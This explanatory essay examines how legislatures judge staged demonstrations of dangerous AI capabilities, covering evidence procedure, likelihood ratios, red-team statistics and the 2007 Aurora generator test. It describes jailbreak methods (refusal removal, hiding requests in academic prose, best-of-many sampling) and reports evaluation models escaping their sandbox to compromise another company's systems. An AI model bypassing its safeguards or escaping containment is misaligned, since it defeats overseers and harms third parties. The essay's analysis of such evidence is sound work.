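# How Legislatures Weigh Staged Demonstrations of Dangerous Capabilities

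## How legislatures take evidence, and what a staged demonstration is

A staged demonstration is an event arranged in advance to persuade or inform an audience that a technology can do something harmful. On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives questioned AI models that no longer refused dangerous requests at a closed-door demonstration. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one of the models how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, as Nickel reported in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

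The kidnapping was an *unrealized harm*, one that someone predicts or shows to be possible but that has not yet occurred outside a test. Lawmakers often have to decide whether to act on such harms. People bring them live demonstrations, tests in which experts play the attacker, scored measurements of what a model can do, undercover audits, forecasts, and testimony from victims of similar harms. What lawmakers do with this evidence depends a good deal on how their legislature takes it.

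### How a committee gathers evidence

Most evidence reaches a legislature through its committees, each of which covers a field such as agriculture or homeland security. The members are not experts in these fields and rely on outsiders to inform them, as Ban, Park and You point out in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025). The English Parliament was summoning witnesses and documents by the early 17th century, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook that the Congressional Research Service writes for members of Congress and their aides. The manual also cites *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court reasoned that a legislature "cannot legislate wisely or effectively in the absence of information".

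Legislatures take formal evidence mainly through public hearings. Under the House rules collected in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), the chair normally announces a hearing at least a week ahead. Each witness files a written statement, briefly summarizes it aloud and then takes questions. Members can send further questions afterward for written reply. The committee may also print charts, letters and staff research as exhibits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (last updated 2006). The published transcript, written statements and follow-up answers make up the *hearing record*. One such record includes Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, which the Google vice president filed for a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity on June 4, 2026.

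This record doesn't capture live demonstrations well. A transcript preserves what people said, so the record contains mainly their remarks about what happened on a screen, unless the presenter also submits a recording or the exact inputs.

Members can vote in open session to close a hearing if disclosure would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information or break a law or House rule. What they hear in the closed hearing stays confidential until the committee votes to release it. The Armed Services and Intelligence Committees treat any classified information they receive, including in briefings, as though they had heard it in closed session.

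Much more information reaches legislators through briefings. The Congressional Research Service describes informal staff contacts and voluntary briefings as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. The rules on public notice, written statements and witnesses' disclosures apply to hearings, not to briefings, so outsiders may have nothing to check.

The House Homeland Security Committee used several of these formats in the spring of 2026. Within a week of the April session, it also met privately with two leading AI developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In May, Anthropic's executives gave members a live demonstration of Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, according to a committee aide who attended and is cited in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at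 advanced AI tool* (2026). At the public hearing in June, witnesses cautioned that AI had lowered the barriers for attackers, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The public can read what Joyce filed for that hearing, but depends on what attendees and presenters chose to tell reporters about the closed sessions.

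Committees also hold roundtables, which are free-flowing conversations outside the hearing format. A House Oversight subcommittee brought AI executives and academics together with members at one titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Min.

If nobody has volunteered the facts a committee wants, it can commission someone to find them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviews and investigates government programs, sometimes for a particular hearing, and its experts frequently testify. Congress once had a comparable body for emerging technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which a new Republican majority abolished in 1995. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You found that after it closed, the committees that had relied most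 on Congress's internal information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Perhaps they had also needed that internal help to decide whom to invite.

### How this differs from a court

In July 1987 a congressional panel questioned Oliver North, a White House aide, about secret arms sales to Iran. North's lawyer kept objecting, as if at a trial, that questions assumed facts nobody had established or that North had already answered them. Senator Daniel Inouye, presiding, replied that "this is not a court of law" and that the rules of evidence did not apply. DeCoux (2008) recounts the exchange in *Does Congress Find Facts or Construct Them?* and concludes that, outside impeachments, Congress has almost no rules for getting at the truth in a hearing. DeCoux proposes that Congress use neutral fact-finders or adopt at least rudimentary standards of evidence.

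A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a civil court usually requires that a claim be more likely true than not. A legislative committee has no fixed standard of proof. Its members may act on a risk they put at one in a hundred, or ignore one they think nearly certain, without breaking any rule. No one screens its expert witnesses for reliability, either. A federal judge can stop an expert with unreliable methods from testifying to a jury, but House rules make a committee the "sole judge" of whether testimony and evidence are pertinent, and evidence can be pertinent without being reliable.

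Some of this looseness is hard to avoid, because a legislature has to make rules for the future, while a trial usually concerns something that has already happened. A strict bar on uncertain evidence would exclude most of what anyone can tell a legislature about a harm that has not yet happened. The drawback is that members have to check the evidence themselves, and they have little time to do it.

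In court, opposing counsel can question an expert at length, but nobody has a right to do that in Congress. Jeff Fort, a witness at a subcommittee hearing, refused to continue without the right to cross-examine and walked out with his counsel. In *United States of America v. Jeff Fort* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that criminal defendants' constitutional right to confront witnesses does not extend to congressional investigations. Members ask the questions, usually in five-minute turns that alternate between the parties. If a member wants to know how many attempts a presenter needed, which model was on the screen and what an ordinary web search would have found, the first answer alone can use up the turn. A committee may allow chosen members or staff to ask questions for longer, up to an hour, but it has to adopt a rule or motion to do so.

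Other safeguards of a trial are also weak. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2006 that most House committees rarely put witnesses under oath, and that staff sometimes discuss the expected line of questioning with them beforehand. A criminal statute against false statements does cover committee investigations, but it punishes lies, and a presenter does not lie by showing only the most striking of twenty genuine results.

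The committee chair decides which witnesses appear. Members of the minority party can demand their own witnesses on at least one day, but the majority still controls scheduling and logistics, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Committees sometimes try to hear all reasonable views and sometimes invite only one side.

Ban and colleagues assembled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up a quarter of the witnesses, corporations supplied about 9 percent, and universities and think tanks together supplied a little over 8 percent. They also counted words associated with analysis, as a rough gauge of how much checkable policy information each kind of witness offered. Officials and researchers used the most of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups used the fewest. In testimony that typically ran about 1,900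 words, an official used only about 32 more analytical words than a citizen did.

Under House rules, nongovernmental witnesses must disclose related federal grants and foreign government payments from the past 36 months, and say whether they serve as a director, officer or adviser of an organization with a stake in the subject. The House-wide rule does not require them to disclose private donors.

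### Words for the evidence

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. When ChatGPT declines to plan a bombing, its safeguards are working. A *jailbroken model* is one whose safeguards someone has removed or bypassed. The April presenters called a model "abliterated" if someone had deactivated its refusal mechanism. A cruder method is to hide a forbidden question in dense academic prose, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

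People who try such tricks to find weaknesses are *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by playing the part of an attacker or misuser. A single trick that works counts as a finding, even if a hundred others failed. A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous task, scored by a stated rule that counts failures as well as successes. For example, evaluators might give a model fifty practice networks to break into and report how many it entered.

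A lawmaker can learn little from either kind of test without a *baseline*, meaning what the same person could achieve without the technology, using, say, a search engine and books. *Uplift* is the difference the model makes, measured against that baseline. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that nonexperts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 in 100 internet users had succeeded (a made-up figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34 in 100 model users, not 47. Uplift on one task may not carry over to another. The same article cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing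 the multistage physical work.

In a *covert test*, investigators hide their identity from the organization they are testing. For example, an auditor might order a restricted chemical under a false company name to see whether the seller checks.

An *incident* is a harmful event that happened outside a test or spread beyond one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The capability evaluation became an incident when it spread to another company's computers.

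### Four uses of evidence

The political scientist Kenneth Lowande, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, sorts congressional oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. A demonstration yields a finding, such as that a particular model gave a particular answer that afternoon. The presenter usually hopes the audience will accept a prediction or recommendation based on it. How far that goes beyond the finding depends on what the lawmakers intend to do with the evidence.

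One vivid and genuine example may be enough to draw attention to an issue. A committee can receive hundreds of proposals and acts on only a few, and the decision to hold a hearing is often a critical point in a bill's life. Garbarino told Axios that meetings with AI companies help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions". Evidence for this purpose has to show that a danger is possible and worth a committee's time, but it doesn't have to show how likely the danger is.

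Shaping a bill's text takes more detail. At markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill, members have to settle which developers and models the law will cover and what those developers must do. The April demonstration was of limited help with this because the presenters used both American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. A drafter could not tell whether a duty on American companies would have prevented any of the answers.

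When a committee is trying to win votes, it matters a lot who is speaking and whom the bill would affect. Ban and colleagues found that officials and researchers make up a larger share of witnesses at hearings without a bill. Once there is a bill, committees turn more to trade associations, labor unions and membership groups, partly to gauge the political consequences and partly to build a case for the measure. A careful evaluation may still matter at this stage, but a member deciding how to vote also wants to know which groups back home will object.

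Overseeing an agency or company calls for evidence that a named organization failed to do something it was supposed to do. After the July breach, nobody disputed that such a thing could happen. The chair and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote jointly to OpenAI's chief executive to request a briefing and ask how the models had got around safeguards and why nobody had identified the activity sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

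### Who stages demonstrations, and what they gain

Everyone who puts on a demonstration for lawmakers gains something from being believed. This interest can affect what the audience sees, since the presenter picks the model, the question and the moment, but it does not make the demonstration false.

A company can benefit from showing Congress that its own product is dangerous, because doing so also shows that the product is powerful and that the company is responsible enough to disclose the danger. Anthropic's session on Mythos presented lawmakers with both a security risk and a commercial product while officials were weighing federal agencies' access to such systems. Political scientists have long treated supplying information as a form of lobbying, and lobbyists regard testifying as an effective way to influence legislation. This gives members a reason to want someone outside the company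 to repeat the test, although it does not show that Anthropic's executives exaggerated anything.

Campaign groups want a law passed or stopped, and a successful demonstration can also bring them publicity and donors. Government researchers have programs to sustain. The April presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, which the Department of Homeland Security funds to study how terrorists adopt new technology. Their expertise is the reason to invite them, and the more seriously Congress takes the threat, the stronger the case for their budget. Auditors at the GAO serve both parties, and an embarrassing error would hurt their standing with each. That gives them a reason to be cautious, although an audit that uncovers a failure still gets more notice than one that finds none.

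Legislators also help produce these demonstrations. They host the sessions, choose the presenters and talk to the press afterward. Two days after the April briefing, the Homeland Security Committee's majority reposted the Politico article on the committee's website, keeping the word "chilling" in the headline. Above the article, staff added the line "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook", although the session had been bipartisan and some of the models were American.

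## What a demonstration can prove, and how strongly

An audience can judge a demonstration by asking what else has to be true before anyone gets hurt, and how likely the demonstration would have been to succeed if there were no real danger. These questions help more than knowing who staged it and why, which doesn't settle whether to believe it.

### From the demonstration to the harm

Suppose a committee watches an AI model break into a computer network. For this ability to cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, roughly seven claims have to hold:

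1. The system did it once.
2. It does it reliably enough to be useful.
3. It works outside the test.
4. A malicious person can get the system.
5. It adds to the baseline.
6. Someone will try.
7. Defenses fail.

A live demonstration establishes that the system performed the task once. If the presenter repeats it in front of the audience, legislators also get a rough idea of how reliably the system performs it, but they usually learn little else.

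More careful tests can prove more. In April 2026, British government testers had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network ten times. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it three times, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder reported that a later version completed it six times out of ten. A committee that watched only one run could have seen either a success or a failure. Even ten runs leave the success rate uncertain, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

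By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a better-secured network called Zero Energy in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a true success rate below about 78% on that network.

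Whether the result carries over to other networks is a question of *external validity*, the extent to which a test's conclusions hold outside test conditions. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate AI systems mainly to predict how they will behave later, so a test without external validity does not serve its main purpose. Zero Energy had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. April's network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

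The British testers had also switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards. This makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but a criminal using the public version has to get past those safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company monitors high-risk users more closely. Neither refusals nor monitoring protects against a model that people can download and alter themselves.

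The baseline model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved Zero Energy, so the newer models clearly offer something the older model does not. The comparison does not show what they would add for a skilled human intruder.

No test of a model can show whether someone will try to use it in an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks this question into how many people would mount a given kind of attack and how many attempts each would make in a year. It relies on experts' estimates because there is little data on harms that people have caused with AI.

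Defenses vary widely between targets. In one exercise, a red team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got into both organizations it tested. The water facility quickly cut the intruders off, but the government organization failed to act on its security alerts, according to Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*.

The probabilities of the seven claims also multiply. If a demonstration makes it certain that the system did it once, and each of the other six claims is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all seven hold is 26%. At 50% each, it is under 2%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same rule for the phases of a cyberattack, all of which have to succeed.

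Multiplying can mislead in the other direction if the attacker gets many tries. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the number of tries needed depends a lot on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose an attack has four steps, each of which works one time in 100. Finishing takes about 100 million attempts on average if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only about 400 if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

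### How far a demonstration should move belief

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison between two probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*:

P(demonstration | real danger) / P(demonstration | no real danger)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the demonstration would succeed if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would succeed if the danger were not real. Multiplying someone's earlier odds that the danger is real by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the demonstration succeed. If the ratio is 1, their odds should stay the same, however dramatic the demonstration was.

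In an example with invented numbers, a member of Congress thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. A presenter then shows a tuned demonstration, meaning one whose model, question and timing were adjusted until it worked. It would succeed 95% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so success is about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the demonstration would succeed in 95 of those. It would also succeed in 540 of the other 900. The danger is real in 95 of the 635 successes, so the member should raise the estimate to about 15%.

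Suppose the tester had instead fixed the model, the questions and the scoring rule in advance. This test is harder to pass, but passing it is much better evidence. It succeeds only 70% of the time when the danger is real, but only 5% of the time when it is not, a ratio of 14. Out of 1,000 alarms, it would succeed for 70 real dangers and 45 false alarms, so a success would raise the member's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to about 61%.

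A failure of the tuned demonstration would have been informative, because it would have lowered the member's estimate from 10% to between 1% and 2%. But a presenter whose demonstration fails in rehearsal is unlikely to bring it to Congress.

Honest reporting does not fully solve this problem if the presenter also designs the test. Suppose legislators will back a bill if they think a danger is at least 50% likely, and their initial estimate is 10%. The presenter picks a test that always succeeds when the danger is real and succeeds one time in nine when it is not. A success then raises their estimate to exactly 50%. The test succeeds 20% of the time, so legislators back the bill twice as often as the danger is real, although nobody has lied to them or reasoned badly.

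The ratio also depends on which claim the evidence is meant to support. One success that others can reproduce is powerful evidence that a model can produce a certain output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) puts the ratio for such a success at 1 divided by the procedure's false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the ratio is 100, enough to raise someone's confidence in the claim from 10% to 92%. The same success has a ratio close to 1 for the claim that someone will use the output to hurt people.

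Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but testers can narrow them down considerably by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one known to lack it. Kaur notes that a 90% success rate sounds alarming, but if the procedure succeeds that often against both kinds of model, it provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. A presenter who reports only that figure leaves out the comparison that a skeptical member needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that not every advanced model passes the test.

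### Successes picked from many attempts

If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A presenter can easily reach 100 attempts by trying 20 wordings on each of five models, and the audience sees only the attempt that worked.

Showing only the best of many attempts can ruin otherwise good evidence. Suppose that a dangerous model gives usable help in 20% of attempts and a harmless one in 1%. The dangerous model is then 20 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt announced in advance. If the presenter makes 100 attempts in private and shows the best, the dangerous model succeeds at least once almost every time and the harmless one 63% of the time. The ratio falls from 20 to about 1.6, the same as for the tuned demonstration. The transcript on the screen could be identical in both cases, so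 a member has to ask how many attempts there were.

Researchers have compared jailbreaking methods without giving each the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which a newer method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The newer method's score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method got only one response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also took an older Llama model, increased the randomness of its answers and repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. That is not far below the 88% another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, although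 the two studies judged success differently.

A success that took many attempts can still be evidence of danger, because an attacker can try again too. How much retrying helps depends on whether the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password works, but someone with 100 different recipes for a pathogen, one of them correct, may have to test them in a laboratory, which is slow and dangerous. A 1% success rate may therefore be enough for hacking but of little use to a beginner in biology.

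### What a clean result certifies

Legislators also hear the opposite kind of evidence, such as a company's assurance that testers sent its model hundreds of dangerous requests and none of them worked. Kaur calculates how reassuring this should be using an *evidential ceiling*, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an elevated risk and an acceptable one on a fixed testing budget. Reassuring and incriminating results have separate ceilings. For a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result is that none of them draws a harmful answer. Rescoring or repackaging the result cannot raise the ceiling.

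Let p be the rate of harmful answers that would count as an elevated risk, and call half that rate acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n independent prompts is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers when tested on all of them, and that an elevated rate of harmful answers is twice the acceptable rate. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, this result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nearly 14, so someone who had thought elevated and acceptable risk equally likely would now put elevated risk at 7%. That person would still put it at about 44% if the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, and at 49% if it is 1 in 10,000.

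A clean result says little about rare harms because a short test would probably miss them anyway. Kaur's figures show how quickly the problem grows:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

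At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that received a million dangerous requests a year would answer about 100 of them. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a feasible maximum. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The maximum is an assumption, and a well-funded tester might exceed it. But real lists contain many variations on the same few templates, so they hold less information than their length suggests. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation among the answers, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

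If a committee is worried that a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, a single harmful answer among 520 is mildly reassuring, because a model with that rate should have produced about five. A committee that hears only "the testers found a failure" could become more worried when it should become less worried. For harms rarer than about 1 in 750, one failure outweighs an otherwise clean run, but in Kaur's comparison it can at most double the odds of elevated risk.

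Skilled red-teamers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur considers a campaign that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If such a campaign finds nothing, that is as reassuring as roughly 4,400 prompts that test for a 1-in-1,000 harm and find none. However, an expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial, not 100. Someone also has to check the 90% figure against a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a check.

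Tests of long tasks have a further weakness. Evaluators often split such a task into stages and start the model at each one, so the strength of the result depends on whether a real attacker must start over after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-stage task in which the model fails all ten attempts at each stage. If the attacker must start over, evaluators can certify with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the attacker keeps their progress, evaluators can certify this for only 10 attempts.

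### Acting on a small probability

Weak evidence can justify action if the harm is large enough. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a legislature can reason the same way by comparing expected losses, which are the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity.

In another invented case, a member thinks there is a 5% chance that any current model can guide a certain catastrophic attack. If one can, the member thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will carry out the attack in the next decade, causing $100 billion in losses. The overall chance is 0.1%. A proposed rule would cost $200 million and halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of $50 million, which is less than the rule costs. Then somebody produces a valid existence proof by having a model guide the attack from start to finish under conditions that outsiders can check. The 5% becomes nearly 100%,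 and the overall chance rises to about 2%. The rule now prevents an expected loss of about $1 billion, so the member should vote for it, even though the attack will probably never happen.

This argument depends heavily on the demonstration being valid. With the tuned demonstration's ratio of 1.6, the 5% would have risen only to about 8%, and the rule would prevent an expected loss of $77 million, still well below its cost.

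AI developers sometimes reason similarly. In August 2026, OpenAI described its response to the hacking abilities of its upcoming Astra model while it was still testing those abilities. Preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

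When the potential loss is large, regulators also need stronger evidence that a release is safe. In Kaur's framework, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should demand a clean result that shifts the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and more than 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

The calculation's weak point is its inputs. If the 2% in the example should have been 0.2%, the rule would not be worth its cost even after a perfect existence proof, and members can learn almost nothing about that number from a demonstration of the model. Real estimates are just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion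 in 2024. Anterola and colleagues describe their own model's inputs as illustrative. They found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support any number, which is a problem because an engineered pandemic is a standard example of a catastrophe worth preventing even if it is unlikely.

A large enough imagined loss will outweigh any burden a rule imposes, so the method can seem to justify almost any rule. Members also have to count any small chance that the rule itself will lead to disaster, for instance by keeping a useful model from the people defending hospitals and power grids. Arithmetic can't settle how much risk a society should accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this choice to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment.

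Instead of voting on the rule straight away, members can often commission a test with its method fixed in advance. In the invented case, a success with a ratio of 14 would raise the 5% to about 42%, and the rule would prevent an expected loss of more than $400 million. A failure would lower the 5% to under 2%, and the rule would prevent an expected loss of only about $16 million. Either result would settle the vote, so a test costing a few million dollars would be well worth the money, unless the attack might come before the results do.

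## Staged demonstrations before AI, from hidden microphones to power generators

Lawmakers were watching staged demonstrations long before AI, and enough time has passed to see how the older ones turned out. Most of the dangers were real, but new laws came years later, owed a lot to other events, or never came. The best documented case is the Aurora test, in which engineers at a US government laboratory wrecked a power generator.

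### How the Aurora test worked

A generator on a power grid has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. If a circuit breaker disconnects it for a fraction of a second, it drifts out of step, and the grid wrenches it back into line when the breaker closes. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory deliberately did this to a diesel generator several times. The mechanical stress eventually damaged the machine, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The control-systems engineer Joe Weiss recalls in Control Global's *18 years later* that the laboratory had already damaged a small motor the same way in 2006.

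Normally, a synchronism check device stops a breaker from closing while the generator is out of step. According to GE Digital Energy, which sells protective equipment for power grids, the Idaho engineers ran the test without this device, assuming that attackers had already hacked it.

Accounts differ on how much hacking the test involved. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Cyber Attack!* (2008) describes hackers invading the plant's control system. Weiss says the engineers used the existing settings of the relays that control the breaker and needed no code. Either way, the test was strong evidence that badly timed switching can wreck a generator, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could get into a working power plant and do the switching.

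Engineers also disagree about whether ordinary protection would stop such an attack. GE points out that standard generator protection already includes the synchronism check. *Aurora Vulnerability* (Bernabeu and Katiraei, 2011) reports that an attacker can get around this protection by opening and closing the breaker within 10 to 15 cycles of the current, a quarter of a second or less in the United States, which is too fast for traditional equipment to react. GE has an interest in defending what it sells, but its objection is easy to test, and lawmakers would have learned a lot from a repeat of the experiment with the check in place.

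### From a private briefing to a public hearing

James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Michael McCaul, its senior Republican, both remembered hearing about the vulnerability in a private briefing in January 2007, two months before the engineers wrecked the generator. So the footage did not alert them to the problem, though it later gave them something to show the public.

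The Department of Homeland Security spent the spring and early summer working on fixes with the companies that own the equipment. It marked the information "for official use only" rather than classifying it, because private owners would have struggled to act on classified material. The electricity and nuclear industries sent out instructions in June.

In late September, someone leaked the video to the press. It shows the generator shaking and smoking. According to the original news report, reposted as CNN (2019), unnamed sources said the same attack could work on the huge generators that supply the country's power, and some experts feared damage that would take months to repair. CNN withheld some details of the experiment at the department's request.

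Langevin's subcommittee held a hearing on October 17. Staff had planned to show the video to the first panel of witnesses, but it wasn't ready, so members watched it before the second panel. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2007), records the screening as "Video plays," followed by Langevin's reaction.

Citing unnamed officials, Chairman Langevin said that terrorists, insiders or foreign states could use the same method against larger generators and other rotating equipment, and cause widespread, long-term damage. McCaul said Aurora had shown that the grid's control systems "can be compromised", and spoke of a vulnerability that could shut down the country's power grids. He noted that 25 nations had cyberwarfare programs, but also called it "a good-news story" because Americans had found the flaw before an enemy did.

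Going from one generator to a national blackout takes several more steps, and a few members asked about them. Bob Etheridge of North Carolina asked how likely one cyberattack was to take out a regional power system. No one gave a probability. Weiss, a witness, said it depended on how many facilities the attackers hit and how stressed the grid was at the time, and that cyberattacks alone could bring the grid down for a significant period. David Whiteley, a vice president of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, said that hitting all the necessary targets at once would take "a significant effort" but was presumably possible.

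Al Green of Texas thanked God for CNN and asked the second panel whether anyone disputed its report. None of the three witnesses did, and Green moved on without asking how the engineers had set up the test. He could usefully have asked about the missing synchronism check.

Weiss told the subcommittee that national laboratories had been showing for three or four years that attackers could open valves and breakers, but that Aurora was the first such demonstration to make "a splash", because people could see the damage. Weiss feared that the attention would lead companies to fix this flaw and ignore others that were probably just as serious.

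### What the industry disputed

The disagreement was about how hard the attack would be to carry out in practice and whether the government needed to force companies to prevent it. No industry witness at the hearing denied that the generator broke. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's work on the fixes, wrote that after 16 months of research some people still dismissed the issue as too difficult to exploit while others called it significant. A few months later, Public Utilities Fortnightly found experts similarly split.

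Roxey argued that voluntary cooperation had worked. By September 20, three months after the instructions went out, the nuclear industry had applied the first round of fixes at all 104 US reactors and to the grid equipment next to them. That is impressive, but it is a weak argument for relying on voluntary cooperation for the rest of the grid. The nuclear industry has few sites and a strong regulator, which had asked every plant to report its progress after 60 and 180 days.

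NERC had issued the rest of the electricity industry only an advisory, which companies could ignore. Langevin asked Whiteley how many had followed it. Whiteley replied that companies had acted or begun to act across about 75 percent of the transmission grid, and he called this "hard data". Langevin was skeptical. He and McCaul had already asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, to investigate.

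### The survey that came two days late

Langevin had asked about a written survey that NERC had supposedly sent to utilities in August. In December, Whiteley wrote to the chairman to correct the record, saying that NERC had sent the survey in October. The form was dated October 19, two days after Whiteley had testified about the results.

Bill Pascrell of New Jersey raised this when the subcommittee met again on May 21, 2008 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security of the Electric Grid*, 2008). He said that when staff asked NERC where the 75 percent figure had come from, it cited conversations at a September meeting in St. Louis. The committee then wrote to the attendees. Almost 20 replied, and according to Pascrell, none reported discussing the fixes with NERC.

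Richard Sergel, NERC's chief executive, apologized for being unclear. He believed NERC had interviewed companies by October, but promised to check where the interviews took place. Pascrell was furious and proposed looking into holding NERC in contempt. Langevin agreed to consider it.

The survey was weak evidence even once it existed, because companies reported only whether their plans were complete, in progress or not under way. By May, NERC was reporting that 94 percent of the short- and medium-term measures were complete or in progress, a figure that does not separate companies that had finished from those that had just begun.

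FERC's staff took a slower approach that yielded better evidence. They interviewed more than 20 utilities of different sizes and kinds, usually for six to eight hours each, about passwords, firewalls, equipment and outside access. None had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted it very differently, and much work remained. Because participation was voluntary, the sample may have made the industry look better prepared than it was.

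All of these utilities asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. Langevin blamed the Department of Homeland Security for not providing enough technical detail to support its test. Television had already shown the generator smoking, but many of the engineers who had to prevent a repeat still didn't understand exactly what they were defending against.

The May hearing also supplied evidence on whether attackers could get in, a step the Idaho test had skipped. At the committee's request, the GAO had audited the Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest public power company. Almost all the office computers and servers it examined lacked important security updates or had poor settings, and badly configured firewalls left a possible route from the office network to the systems that run the power plants. The auditors made 92 recommendations. Langevin believed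 that such problems were typical of the industry, though an audit of one company can't establish that.

### Eight years to an emergency power

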